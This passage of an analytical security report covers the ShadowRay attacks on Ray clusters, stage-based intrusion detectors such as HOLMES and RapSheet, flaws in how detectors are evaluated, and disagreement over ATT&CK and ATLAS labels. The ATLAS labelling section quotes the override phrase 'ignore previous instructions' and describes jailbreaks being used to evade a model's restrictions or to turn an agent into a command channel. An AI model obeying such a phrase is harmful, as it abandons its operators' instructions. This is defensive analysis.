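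Oligo disclosed the attacks on 26 March 2024, according to the R Street Institute's *Lessons Learned from the “ShadowRay” Campaign*. The earliest trace was a reverse shell from 5 September 2023, so attackers had been active for nearly seven months by then (Oligo says at least seven). Most of the details come from Oligo, but the OECD's *Critical Unpatched Ray AI Framework Vulnerability Exploited in Widespread Attacks* (2024) classifies the event as an incident because independent researchers had confirmed the exploitation and harm.

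Several ordinary records exposed the attackers:

- Ray's job history contained the commands they had submitted, including one that read the file of password hashes.
- The command lines of their cryptocurrency miners included a username and the address of a mining pool. On the pool's public leaderboard, the attackers ranked 148th out of 3,216.
- Public data showed that an attacker's server had been accepting connections since 5 September 2023.

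The victims' own dashboards had shown the job history all along. It seems that nobody had treated it as a security record, perhaps because Ray is meant to run new jobs. A malware scan might not have helped either, since one of the attackers' scripts passed all 59 scanners on the VirusTotal service.

MITRE's *ShadowRay* (2024) maps the campaign to ten ATT&CK techniques and sub-techniques, none of them specific to AI. One is System Network Configuration Discovery, the same ambiguous technique that the help desk's commands match. Here it refers to DNS queries, the lookups computers make to find an internet address. The attackers used them to learn which machines had run their code. One more lookup would hardly stand out in a DNS log, but it would be much more suspicious alongside an unfamiliar job in Ray's history.

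Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, report that a different group was exploiting the same weakness in November 2025, and possibly had been since September 2024. The researchers counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, some of them decoys, compared with a few thousand in the first investigation. The attackers used Ray's own scheduler to run their program on every machine in a cluster, and read the error messages in the job history to find out why earlier attempts had failed.

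This group hid its miners better, disguising them as system processes and limiting some to about 60% of a cluster's processors. On one cluster, Ray's dashboard showed 0% use of the graphics processors while the miner occupied 23.9 GB of their memory. A team that relied on the dashboard would have missed the miner, so investigators need to check the job history against records from outside Ray, such as the cloud provider's.

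The Hacker News' *TeamPCP Worm Exploits Cloud Infrastructure to Build Criminal Infrastructure* (2026) reports that a worm observed around 25 December 2025 also got in through exposed Ray dashboards, among other routes. Attackers have since exploited a different weakness in Ray, CVE-2025-62593. According to SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution*, the attack works if a developer running a vulnerable version visits a malicious website, so keeping the dashboard off the internet is not enough to prevent it. Ray 2.52.0 fixes the weakness.

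### Detection guidance in ATT&CK and ATLAS

A team turning such records into detection rules will find much more help in ATT&CK. For company networks, version 20 has 703 detection strategies, which describe how to detect particular techniques, and 1,770 analytics, which give more specific logic for systems such as Windows or Linux. MITRE also lists 106 data components, or types of record, such as File Access and User Account Authentication. ATT&CK has almost as many strategies as techniques and sub-techniques, of which there are 706, and about 2.5 analytics per strategy. These totals don't show how well the resulting rules perform.

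Technique entries in the ATLAS data file have no fields for any of these. A few descriptions contain hints, such as the remark about files on the victim's own servers. The logging mitigation lists what to record but gives little guidance on what to look for. For AI agents, it advises logging tool calls "to detect malicious calls" without explaining how to recognise one.

MITRE's D3FEND, a catalogue of defensive methods, doesn't supply the missing information for model extraction. Its page on the parent technique, *Exfiltration via AI Inference API*, lists no artifacts (the files, traffic and other digital objects that an attack involves).

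Teams can use ATT&CK's guidance for the 28 ATLAS techniques that link to it. This works fairly well for a stolen login, although they may have to adjust the rules for training jobs that run at night under service accounts. For most other techniques, they have to write their own guidance.

Some ATLAS case studies name the records that investigators used. For example, the study of criminals reselling access to AI models draws on CloudTrail, Amazon's log of activity in a cloud account. A company that uses Amazon's AI service can check whether it keeps the same log and whether anyone would notice an intruder's requests in it. Otherwise, the company may first learn of the attack from its bill, which could grow by up to $46,000 a day for a single model, according to an estimate cited by MITRE.

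## Do detectors built on attack stages find more attacks or raise fewer false alarms?

Detectors built on attack stages probably raise fewer false alarms, but the evidence is limited and comes from conventional networks. In small tests, these detectors ranked simulated attacks above almost all harmless activity. Most of them also trace which event caused which, and some filter out routine behaviour, so the stages may not explain most of this result. Isolating the effect of the stages would require running the same detector on the same records with and without the stage labels. The papers on the research systems HOLMES, RapSheet and SAGE don't report such a test, although one comparison for RapSheet comes close.

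### HOLMES

*HOLMES* (Milajerdi, Gjomemo and colleagues, 2018) describes a detector for slow, multi-step intrusions. The detector builds a provenance graph from the operating system's records and checks the graph against rules for suspicious behaviour. The researchers based the rules on ATT&CK techniques and assigned each to one of seven attack stages, from initial compromise to cleanup.

Most rules also have a causal condition. For example, a command such as whoami, which prints the current user's name, counts as internal reconnaissance only if HOLMES can trace it back to an earlier initial compromise. The connection must also be fairly close, which HOLMES measures by counting the separate programs an attacker would have to take over to control the whole path between two events. The count is one if a hacked web server starts another program, and two if the server writes to a log file that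 an administrator later opens with an unrelated program. In the tests, HOLMES ignored paths with a count above three.

HOLMES also filters out routine behaviour. It learned from four days of ordinary activity which rules harmless programs set off and how much data those programs usually read. For example, a web server may read the password file once when it starts, but reading much more than that would look suspicious.

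HOLMES then scores each connected group of events:

1. For each of the seven stages, it takes the most severe match and converts the severity to a number: 2 for low, 6 for medium, 8 for high and 10 for critical. A stage without a match gets 1.
2. It raises each number to the power of a weight, which rises from 1.1 for the first stage to 1.7 for the last.
3. It multiplies the results and raises an alarm if the product reaches a threshold.

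In one simulated attack, a user visited a malicious website, and the attacker took over the computer, stole data and deleted the malware. The last column shows how the score grew:

| Stage | Most severe match | Number | Weight | Score so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial compromise | Critical | 10 | 1.1 | 12.6 |
| Foothold | Medium | 6 | 1.2 | 108 |
| Privilege escalation | None | 1 | 1.3 | 108 |
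| Internal reconnaissance | High | 8 | 1.4 | 1,987 |
| Lateral movement | None | 1 | 1.5 | 1,987 |
| Completing the mission | High | 8 | 1.6 | 55,342 |
| Cleaning up | Medium | 6 | 1.7 | 1,163,881 |

HOLMES multiplies the stages' scores, so each new stage increases the total sharply. Repeated matches in the same stage add nothing unless they are more severe, so a program that sets off one low-severity rule a thousand times scores only about 2.

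The researchers first tested HOLMES on nine simulated attacks in 20 days of records from seven computers, collected in a research programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The attacks scored between 608 and 4,649,220, and no harmless activity scored above 338, so any threshold between 338 and 608 would have separated the attacks from the harmless activity. But the researchers chose the threshold after seeing these scores, and the lowest-scoring attack scored less than twice as much as the highest-scoring harmless activity.

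A two-week live test is better evidence, because the researchers fixed the settings beforehand and didn't know what the attackers would do. They set the threshold at 1,378, which the weakest attack in the first test would not have reached. They noticed no missed attacks, but HOLMES raised some false alarms when administrators logged in remotely from unfamiliar addresses. It treated each login as a possible break-in and added the administrator's next actions to the score. Stage labels can make a false alarm more convincing, because ordinary administration can resemble several stages of an attack. In another two weeks of purely harmless activity, HOLMES raised no false alarms.

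Milajerdi and colleagues did not compare HOLMES with an existing product or a simple method such as counting alerts, so their results show that it can find attacks like these, but not that it finds more than other detectors would.

### RapSheet

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) tools monitor individual computers, and many label their alerts with ATT&CK techniques. In *Tactical Provenance Analysis for Endpoint Detection and Response Systems*, Hassan, Bates and Marino present RapSheet, which groups and ranks alerts from one such tool, made by the security company Symantec.

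The test used a week of records from 34 computers that a Symantec product development team was using for its normal work. During that week, Symantec's attack specialists carried out five simulated attacks on three of the computers. Three were variants of an attack modeled on the intrusion group APT29, one imitated another group, APT3, and one was a custom data theft. The tool's 67 rules produced 58,096 alerts, of which 1,104, or 1.9%, came from the attacks.

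RapSheet finds the earliest alert in a causal chain and groups it with the later alerts that follow from it. This reduced the 58,096 alerts to 681 groups, though the analyst still has to find the five that contain the attacks. The reduction comes from the causal links, not the ATT&CK labels.

RapSheet's second step scores the groups. Each alert gets 3 to 15 points: twice the severity of its technique plus the likelihood that the technique succeeds, each rated from 1 to 5. RapSheet then puts a group's alerts in order of time, finds the longest series that follows the order of the tactics in ATT&CK's table, and multiplies the scores in that series. It skips alerts that don't fit, so an attacker can't lower the score by adding irrelevant steps.

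The researchers compared RapSheet's scoring with a simpler method that multiplies the scores of all the alerts in a group after removing duplicates. In a made-up example, an attack sets off alerts for Execution, Defense Evasion, Discovery and Lateral Movement, in that order, with scores of 9, 8, 7 and 12. Both methods give the attack 6,048. A harmless installer runs five different scripts, each setting off an Execution alert with a score of 9. The simpler method gives the installer 59,049, well above the attack. RapSheet gives the installer only 9 because it appears to count each tactic once.

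In the experiment, a real attack had a 0.99 chance of ranking above a randomly chosen false group with RapSheet's scoring, compared with 0.79 with the simpler method. A threshold low enough to catch all five attacks let through 15 of the 676 false groups. An analyst would have had to read 20 groups, five of them real, rather than tens of thousands of alerts.

This comparison is the closest the three systems come to a test of stages, but both methods used technique labels to score individual alerts. Unlike the simpler method, RapSheet's also uses the order of the tactics and stops repeated alerts for one tactic from inflating the score. Counting each tactic once, in any order, might have worked just as well. The test also had only five attacks, three of them very similar, so the figure of 0.99 could change considerably in another test.

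RapSheet can't find an attack that sets off no alerts, because it only groups and ranks what the EDR tool has already reported. It could still help a team find more attacks indirectly. Hassan and colleagues argue that better ranking lets a team keep using rules that would otherwise produce too many false alarms.

RapSheet may also help with slow attacks, which can last longer than the few days that EDR tools often keep their records. It can shrink the stored graph by removing events that can't connect present or future alerts. On average, this removed 63% of the connections in the graph, so a computer could keep records for about 2.7 times as long. However, the reduction depends on the rules that raise alerts, and if an early step sets off no alert, RapSheet may delete the events that connect it to later steps.

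### SAGE

In *SAGE*, Nadeem, Verwer and Yang (2021) tried to reconstruct attacks from network alerts alone, without a provenance graph. They used 330,270 alerts from the 2018 Collegiate Penetration Testing Competition, in which six student teams spent nine hours attacking the network of a fictional car company.

SAGE labels each alert with the service under attack and an attack stage based on ATT&CK. It groups bursts of similar alerts into "episodes" and arranges these in order for each pair of attacker and victim. It learns from these sequences which steps tend to lead to serious ones, such as data theft, and draws a graph of the routes to each objective. Because it uses the context of each alert, SAGE can distinguish a scan at the beginning of an attack from one halfway through, even if the alerts are identical.

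The result was 93 graphs averaging about 22 steps each. One graph shows three teams stealing data from the same computer, and the teams reported taking credentials from a chat application there. The graphs also show that when a team reached the same objective again, its later route was shorter than its first in 84.5% of cases.

SAGE reduced 330,270 alerts to 93 graphs, but the test didn't measure false alarms. The student teams' attacks produced the alerts, so SAGE didn't have to distinguish attacks from ordinary business activity. The researchers also had no complete record of what each team did, so they couldn't check how many attack steps the graphs left out. *SAGE* is therefore evidence that stages can help summarise a known attack, which is useful for tracing but is a different task from detection.

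Much of the reduction didn't depend on the stages either. Discarding alerts that repeated within a second cut the total by 78%, to about 71,000. SAGE used the stage labels only afterwards, when it combined the remaining alerts into about 3,900 episodes.

Some attack steps may be missing from the graphs. According to *Robust Attack Graph Generation* (2022), SAGE requires a sequence of alerts to match a path in its model exactly and can miss infrequent alerts. This is a drawback for tracing because a rare alert may be the only record of how the attacker got in.

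### What the comparisons changed

The researchers did test some parts of their systems separately:

| System | Change | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOLMES | Switched off the filter for routine behaviour | Stages and causal links | Attacks and harmless activity harder to separate |
| HOLMES | Switched off the check for distant causal connections | Stages and filter | Attacks and harmless activity harder to separate |
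| HOLMES | Added the stage scores instead of multiplying them | Stages, links and filter | Smaller margin between attacks and harmless activity |
| RapSheet | Multiplied all the alert scores in a group, regardless of tactic | Causal groups and technique scores | Ranking measure fell from 0.99 to 0.79 |
| SAGE | Replaced its sequence model with simpler ones | Stage labels | Worse predictions of the alert sequences |

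HOLMES clearly benefited from its filter and from discounting distant connections. RapSheet benefited from its tactic-based scoring method, but it's unclear whether the order of the tactics mattered. Neither system was compared with a version that had no attack-stage labels.

A more informative experiment would keep the alerts and causal links fixed and score them with the correct tactics, with random tactics, and with no tactics. If random tactics worked nearly as well as the correct ones, the benefit would probably come from counting different kinds of alerts. This is quite possible, since Uetz and colleagues got good rankings just by counting the different rules that fired on a machine.

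The same question applies to newer systems that use stages for ranking. For example, *RAPID* (2024) describes a detector that combines how unusual the events are with how many kill-chain phases the attacker has reached. A good ranking could come from either measure.

### Later checks on provenance-based detectors

HOLMES and RapSheet both depend on provenance graphs, and recent research gives reasons to be careful with claims about detectors that use them. That research mostly examines machine learning models that look for unusual activity in a graph, so it doesn't show that the stage-based results are wrong. But the two groups of detectors have similar problems with data and measurement.

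Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, examined the published code of nine detectors, none of them HOLMES, RapSheet or SAGE. One of the nine, ThreaTrace, had a reported precision (the share of alarms that are real) of 93.8% on a DARPA dataset. But only seven of its 994 alarms were on items that its own answer key listed as part of the attack, a precision of 0.7%.

The difference comes from how ThreaTrace's evaluation counted success. The evaluation could count an attack item as detected if an alarm was within two steps of it in the graph, and it ignored false alarms within that distance of the attack. An alarm near an attack may well help an analyst, but a precision of 0.938 greatly overstates the share of alarms that point directly at the attack.

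Precision also depends on which list of attack items researchers use to score the alarms. With the same alarms, another detector, MAGIC, had a precision of 0.944 under one list and less than 0.001 under another. Moon and colleagues don't say which list is right, but they argue that two precision figures aren't comparable unless the researchers used the same list and the same way of counting.

The evaluations of four of the nine detectors also used the test answers to choose which model version or settings to report. In one set of experiments, removing this advantage lowered scores by 0.16 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ranking of the detectors stayed the same, so such a comparison can identify the better detector while exaggerating how good it is.

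Moon and colleagues also show that the number of false alarms can depend heavily on the data used to set the threshold. A common rule is to raise an alarm whenever something scores higher than any harmless activity seen during a trial period. For one detector, using only part of a day's trial data raised the typical number of false alarms from 2 to 464. The threshold for HOLMES also depended partly on the highest harmless score its researchers saw. They might have seen higher harmless scores, and needed a different threshold, if they had observed more computers for longer.

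Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, retested several learned detectors under the same conditions on four DARPA datasets. They compared them with a very simple baseline that flags any program name or file path that did not appear during training. On some of the main measures, this baseline matched or beat the selected learned detectors. The attacks in these datasets evidently left unfamiliar names, so a detector could find them without using any information about how the attack worked.

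The evaluation of HOLMES lacked this sort of baseline. Its data came from the same DARPA programme, so a list of familiar names might have found some of the same attacks. But such a list couldn't have shown how the steps fitted together, which is a large part of what HOLMES is for.

A detector that finds an attack may not be able to trace it. Guerra and colleagues report that several detectors raised an alarm for an attack but recovered too little of it for an investigation. Their own more complex model clearly improved on the other learned detectors on only one of the four datasets, the one with the most complete and varied records. They also summarise two earlier re-evaluations. Bilot and colleagues found that a simple detector could match or beat more complex ones on many DARPA datasets, and Abrar and colleagues found that incomplete code, unavailable data and unclear procedures made it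 difficult to verify published results.

It's also uncertain how well these methods work in commercial products. *Carbon Filter* (2024) says that methods based on causal links have shown promise in small test environments but have trouble handling the volume of data in commercial EDR tools. *How to Effectively Trace Provenance on Windows Endpoint Detection & Response Telemetry* (Liu, Inam and colleagues, 2026) says that most academic work uses detailed records from Linux and similar systems, and that graphs from Windows are much noisier. The RapSheet team also had to collect extra records of messages between Windows programs, because the causal chains broke without them.

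### KillChainGraph and its 99% score

Much of the research on ATT&CK is about threat intelligence, which often means extracting techniques from written reports, rather than detecting attacks on live systems. *MITRE ATT&CK Applications in Cybersecurity and The Way Forward* (Jiang, Meng and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 417 papers and classed 126 under threat intelligence, compared with 27 under detecting advanced attacks and 25 under intrusion detection systems. High scores in this field may therefore measure how well a system sorts text.

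That is the case for Singh, Dhanraj and Huang (2025), in *KillChainGraph*, who report F1 scores from 97.47% to 99.83%. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of real cases that a system finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

At the threshold where RapSheet caught all five attacks, its precision was 25%, giving an F1 score of 40%. KillChainGraph's results look much better, but they come from a different and probably much easier task.

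The researchers took descriptions of techniques from ATT&CK and used a language model to assign each technique to one of the seven kill-chain stages. For each stage, they then trained models to identify a technique from its description. A false positive in this test is a description that a model matches to the wrong technique. The data contained no system records or harmless events, so the score doesn't measure how many attacks KillChainGraph would detect or how many false alarms it would raise. It also doesn't measure how well the language model assigned techniques to stages, because the researchers did that step before training the models.

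The score may be unreliable even as a measure of text classification. The researchers created additional examples by replacing words, paraphrasing, and translating descriptions into another language and back. They don't say whether they prevented versions of the same description from appearing in both the training and test sets. If they didn't, a model could do well by recognising reworded text. Their summary also reports an F1 score of 99.83% for the combined model, but the highest in their results table is 99.31%.

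KillChainGraph's one demonstration on a complete attack story is much less impressive than its scores. In the story, the attacker looks for subdomains, sends a malicious Word document and steals financial data over an encrypted connection. For reconnaissance, KillChainGraph predicts information gathering from Confluence, a company wiki that the story doesn't mention. For the final stage, it predicts password cracking instead of data theft. It also links techniques when their descriptions are similar, which doesn't show that one made the other possible.

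### When the evidence is a query or a training example

The experiments with HOLMES, RapSheet and SAGE involved web servers, office computers and a simulated company network. None included attacks on a training pipeline, a model server or an AI agent, so any claim about those systems depends on how similar their evidence is to the evidence from the systems tested.

The results should carry over best to the conventional parts of an attack. If an intruder logs in to a server and copies a model file, the operating system can record the login, the program that read the file and the connection that sent it out. HOLMES already has a rule for programs that read sensitive files, and a company could list its model files as sensitive. The ShadowRay attackers probably also left a trail that a provenance graph could have captured.

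HOLMES's filter for routine behaviour would need adjusting. It was built from four days of activity, but the company in the constructed case retrains its model every two weeks. A four-day sample could easily miss the retraining job, and HOLMES might then flag a routine read of the whole training set as suspicious.

Queries are harder to trace because a single program may answer thousands of customers, and the operating system can record only the data going into and out of that program. A provenance graph built from these records could connect every answer to every earlier query. Guerra and colleagues describe this as a general problem with long-running programs, whose causal histories become large and noisy. To separate one customer's queries from another's, the company would need records from the model server that include the account and text of each query. The results for HOLMES and RapSheet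 don't show how well their methods would work on such records.

Training examples cause a similar problem. If a model is trained on a million examples and 500 are poisoned, a provenance graph connects all million to the model in the same way, so it doesn't show which ones are poisoned. The graph would be more useful for finding which account changed the examples, if the change happened on the company's own systems.

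Some attacks on models also include steps that no recorded causal link connects. In the constructed case, the company has no record connecting the theft of the model to the later requests from another address, so HOLMES and RapSheet would most likely put them in separate groups. SAGE would separate them too, because it builds a different sequence for each attacker's address. Milajerdi and colleagues acknowledge that HOLMES may need further analysis to connect steps that have different entry points and no recorded flow of information between them.

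Stage labels could be particularly useful for connecting events when causal links are missing, but the results from HOLMES and RapSheet provide little evidence about how well this works. Both systems used labels only to score events that they had already connected by cause.

RapSheet's use of the order of tactics could even be a disadvantage. Hassan and colleagues argue that an attacker often can't carry out one tactic before completing another, such as moving to other computers before discovering them. This is reasonable for many conventional intrusions. But an attacker who steals a malware detector in order to evade it moves backwards through the table, from Exfiltration to Defense Evasion. RapSheet's method would count only one of these steps, although the theft made the evasion possible.

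## Do analysts and tools give the same evidence the same label?

Analysts and tools often choose different techniques for the same evidence. *MITRE ATT&CK® Framework Explained*, a guide from the security company Group-IB, presents ATT&CK as a common language in which T1547.001, Registry Run Keys, means the same thing across teams and vendors. A Run key is a Windows setting that starts a program whenever a user logs in, so intruders use it to keep their malware running. Researchers who study labelling also use this example, but to show that people and software easily confuse the technique with others.

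If two analysts label a step differently, they may look for different missing steps and end up with different accounts of the same attack. Nearly all measurements of this problem concern ATT&CK, and most use written threat reports instead of raw alerts.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the share of items that two analysts label in the same way, but it can be very misleading when a label is rare. Suppose two analysts read 100 alerts and decide whether each one shows Valid Accounts. Both say yes ten times, but they agree on only four of those alerts:

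| | Second analyst: yes | Second analyst: no |
|---|---|---|
| First analyst: yes | 4 | 6 |
| First analyst: no | 6 | 84 |

They agree on 88% of the alerts, mostly because both left the same 84 unpicked. Two people who each picked ten alerts at random would also agree on most alerts.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula:

κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)

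Here p_o is the observed agreement, 0.88. The expected agreement, p_e, is the agreement two analysts would reach by chance if each kept their own rate of yes answers. In the example, p_e is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.33. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By convention, values above 0.6 are acceptable and values above 0.8 are strong.

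The gap between raw agreement and kappa can be even larger in practice. In *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020), which is not about security, two people agreed 98.99% of the time on whether a rarely used tag applied to an example, but their kappa for that tag was nearly zero.

Studies of threat reports often use F1 instead, treating one analyst's list of techniques as the answer key for the other's. In the example above, F1 is 2 × 4 ÷ (10 + 10), or 0.40. The score excludes the 84 alerts that neither analyst picked, so rare labels don't inflate it.

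Agreement figures from small samples are imprecise. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares an expert ranking of risks to language model applications with a ranking based on incidents. For the 17 risks that could be compared, kappa is 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the agreement may be no better than chance. The study measures agreement on the order of risks, not on technique labels.

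A high kappa doesn't prove that the labels are right, because two analysts who learned from the same case study could make the same mistake.

### How often people agree

Savchenko's *How Hard Is It to Speak ATT&CK?* reports preliminary results from the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg (FAU). As part of their training, computer science students (23 in 2023, 13 in 2024 and 8 in 2025) examined the digital traces of attacks and tried to reconstruct the tactics, techniques and procedures. They recognised about 80% of the procedures but chose the wrong technique about two-thirds of the time. If the two-thirds refers to the procedures they recognised, they found and correctly labelled about 27% of all the procedures.

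One of the procedures was a PowerShell command that lists the network drives connected to a computer. A student could easily see that the attacker was gathering information but still hesitate between two techniques, Network Share Discovery and System Network Connections Discovery. Both belong to the Discovery tactic, so the student would get the tactic right with either one.

These groups were small, and working analysts may well do better. The researchers are now surveying practitioners. In FAU's *Study survey*, participants see a piece of evidence, read that two colleagues disagree about the technique, and say which one they would choose and how confident they are on a scale from 1 to 5. They also say how much detail they need in their job. The team doesn't appear to have published results yet. FAU's *Help us understand how ATT&CK techniques are interpreted in practice* states that there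 are no strictly correct answers, so the survey will probably be better at measuring how often analysts differ than how often they are wrong.

The other studies asked people to label threat reports. *Modeling Semantic Ambiguity* (Meng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a result for *AnnoCTR* (2024), a dataset of such reports. Two annotators listed the techniques in the same documents, and their agreement was only 54%, measured by F1. If each had listed ten techniques, they would have had five or six in common. The agreement study appears to have covered only nine documents, and a single expert labelled the techniques in the full dataset.

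*CTI2TTP* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports higher agreement than AnnoCTR. Expert annotators worked independently on 150 reports and reached a kappa of 0.76, then settled their disagreements using MITRE's definitions. It's hard to say why agreement was higher, because the two studies used different reports, instructions and measures of agreement.

For *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (2026), two researchers judged whether 147 existing ATT&CK labels were correct, using a three-point scale. Their agreement was 0.67, measured by a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. They disagreed fairly often, even with this more lenient measure and although checking a label should be easier than choosing one from hundreds.

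All three studies may make labelling look easier than it is during an investigation. Whoever writes a threat report has already decided what happened and left out most of the irrelevant events, but an analyst with a log has to do both before labelling anything.

### How well software does

Many research groups have tried to extract techniques from reports automatically. In *SoK*, Büchel, Paladini and colleagues (2025) found 40 papers on the subject, but couldn't compare their results because the datasets and lists of techniques differed. They therefore rebuilt the 16 basic methods in these papers and tested them under the same conditions.

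Language models and trained classifiers did best when the software only had to choose from a short list of techniques known in advance, which is how most papers test their methods. When any technique in ATT&CK could appear, they did worse than an older approach that uses hand-written rules to search the text for particular words and grammatical patterns. An analyst tracing a new attack is in the second situation, because they don't know beforehand which techniques the attacker used.

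Büchel and colleagues report that existing methods seem unable to exceed a certain level of performance, and conclude that none is reliable enough to use without supervision. They suggest using the rule-based approach to propose many techniques for an analyst to check.

A high score on one dataset may not carry over to another. Meng and colleagues cite the TTPXHunter system, whose developers reported an F1 of 92% on their own data. Its accuracy was 22.5% on a dataset that other researchers built. The comparison isn't exact, because F1 and accuracy are different measures and the second dataset appears to contain synthetic text.

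Meng and colleagues also ran a more careful test with two sets of sentences, one from MITRE's examples in ATT&CK and the other from threat reports that experts had labelled. The scores below are F1 averaged over techniques, so a rare technique counts as much as a common one.

| Method | ATT&CK's own examples | Threat reports | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTPXHunter, trained on ATT&CK's examples | 0.883 | 0.313 | 65% |
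| GPT-5.2, without extra training | 0.592 | 0.347 | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, without extra training | 0.638 | 0.339 | 47% |
| SAMF, the researchers' own method | 0.641 | 0.391 | 39% |

The researchers think TTPXHunter's score fell so far mainly because it had learned the peculiarities of its training data. That probably explains why its score fell further than the others'. But the two general-purpose language models also lost more than 40% of their scores, although nobody had trained them specifically on the first dataset. The threat reports must therefore be harder to label, or the experts who labelled them must have applied the techniques differently from MITRE. The reports' sentences were three times as long on average (39 words against 13), so they may have described more than one action.

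Newer language models may do better, and the way people use them matters a great deal. Cheng and colleagues tested GPT-4o, an older model. When they asked it to reason through a whole report and list the techniques, its F1 was 58%. Their own system, which also uses a language model, breaks the work into four steps:

1. It splits the report into single actions.
2. It finds the sentences that describe each action.
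3. It proposes several possible techniques for the action.
4. It compares each one with MITRE's definition and keeps only those that the sentences clearly support.

This raised F1 to 87%. For techniques that appeared in fewer than five reports, it rose from 31% to 73%. These are large gains, but the same researchers built the system and the benchmark, so an independent test would be useful. The system chooses only parent techniques, not sub-techniques.

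Cheng and colleagues got an F1 of only 7% from TTPDrill, a rule-based system. This seems to contradict the finding that rules do better in realistic conditions, but TTPDrill is just one such system, and its developers wrote its list of attacker actions by hand in 2017.

Errors in the benchmarks add to the uncertainty. Cheng and colleagues found many wrong and missing labels in TRAM, which they call the most widely used benchmark, and published a corrected version. If the training and test data contain the same kinds of errors, software can score well by repeating them. The data published with *SoK* include a version of TRAM, so label errors may have affected that comparison too.

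### Why the labels differ

Many techniques describe different aspects of the same action. Suppose an intruder runs a script that adds malware to a Run key. An analyst could choose T1547.001 because the malware now starts at login, T1112 (Modify Registry) because Run keys are part of the Windows registry, or T1059 (Command and Scripting Interpreter) because the intruder used a script. Büchel and colleagues use the first two as their example of confusing labels and point out that the difference lies in the attacker's intent, which a single sentence may not reveal.

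All three labels could be correct. If one analyst records only T1547.001 and another records all three, their F1 is 50% even though they agree about what happened. Low agreement can therefore come from different recording habits, which a team can fix fairly easily by agreeing on a rule.

Analysts also differ in how much detail they record. One may write T1547 where another writes T1547.001, and a strict comparison would count this as a disagreement. Meng and colleagues avoided the problem by converting every sub-technique to its parent. In an early test, a simple method chose sub-techniques reasonably well, with F1 scores of 81% and 71% on the two datasets, so they concluded that choosing the parent technique is the main difficulty.

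Sometimes the evidence has too little detail to show which label is right. Meng and colleagues give this example: "The adversary acquired administrative credentials from the server." One expert might choose T1003 (OS Credential Dumping), assuming that the attacker copied the passwords from memory. Another might choose T1552 (Unsecured Credentials), assuming that somebody had left them in a file.

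Stealing passwords from memory and stealing them from a file both come under Credential Access, so the traced path would look much the same with either label. An uncertain label can therefore be good enough for tracing an attack, but the team needs to know which technique was used to choose the right response. If the passwords came from memory, those of everyone who recently logged in to that server may have been stolen. If they came from a file, the team has to find the file and change the passwords in it.

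### Labels in ATLAS

None of these studies tested ATLAS. There's little reason to expect better agreement with it, since its techniques overlap in similar ways and analysts have probably had less practice using it.

An analyst who finds "ignore previous instructions" in a log could reasonably label it LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051), LLM Jailbreak (AML.T0054), or both. MITRE describes prompt injection as often making a model ignore its original instructions. Jailbreaking means getting a model to ignore its safety restrictions, and MITRE lists writing those same words as one method.

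The tactic can be just as uncertain. According to MITRE, an attacker may jailbreak a model to get past its restrictions (Defense Evasion), to use tools they shouldn't have access to (Privilege Escalation), or to turn an AI agent into a channel for sending instructions (Command and Control). The prompt could be identical in all three cases, so the analyst would have to look at what the model did next to choose a tactic.

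A flood of queries could similarly be labeled Denial of AI Service (AML.T0029), which aims to slow or stop the service, or Excessive Queries (AML.T0034.000), which aims to overload it and run up the victim's costs. MITRE notes that the second can also make the service unavailable. The choice affects how serious the attack looks, because MITRE grades the first technique as Demonstrated and the second only as Feasible. A team that filters out Feasible techniques would keep the flood only if the analyst had labeled it Denial of AI Service.

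The retailer's 300,000 weekend queries could fit either of these labels, as well as the two for copying a model.

Some errors come from misusing the identifiers. A page from the cloud and security company Akamai lists AML.T0025 as "Exfiltration via AI Model" and uses it for sensitive data that employees submit to AI tools. In MITRE's file, AML.T0025 is "Exfiltration via Cyber Means" and covers attackers who steal models or other information by conventional methods. MITRE gave this label to the theft in the Azure exercise.

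Someone who combined reports by identifier could therefore count an employee pasting a contract into a chatbot and an intruder stealing a model under the same label, even though the first case may not involve an attacker. Relabeling the employee's case as AML.T0024, Exfiltration via AI Inference API, wouldn't help much, because that technique covers attackers who query a model to extract private information.

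One page can't show how common such errors are, but software can easily catch them by comparing each name and identifier with MITRE's file. Analysts who copy a label from a company's website should make the same comparison. It would not catch a valid label applied to the wrong behaviour.

### Is an imperfect label better than free text?

A defender of the matrices could reply that free text is worse. Group-IB points out that before ATT&CK, security companies used their own terms and their reports varied widely in structure. If one analyst writes "stole admin logins" and another writes "harvested privileged accounts", software may not recognise that the two phrases mean the same thing. If the analysts choose T1003 and T1552 instead, a colleague can see where they disagree, read both definitions and look for evidence to settle it.

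This is a good argument for using labels, but as with the MuddyWater report, each label needs a confidence value. Analysts should also record any alternative that would change the response. For the stolen credentials, an analyst might write "T1003, confidence 50; T1552, confidence 40", followed by the sentence from the report. Another analyst might prefer T1552, but both entries would still list the same two techniques. If the server's records later show a program reading the memory of LSASS, the Windows login process, the team can raise the value for T1003 and lower the one for T1552.

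Analysts need a limit on how many alternative labels they can list, because someone who lists six for every step will agree with nearly everyone without providing useful information. For techniques that a team often confuses, a short written rule may work better. SAMF, a method from Meng and colleagues, produces similar notes by having a language model compare similar sentences that have different labels and explain how to tell the techniques apart. When they used these notes to check other software's answers on the threat reports, the scores improved for every method they tried. They didn't test whether the notes help human analysts, but a team could do so with little effort by having two people label the same 50 alerts before and after adopting them.

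## Does a rule for every technique mean that attacks are detected?

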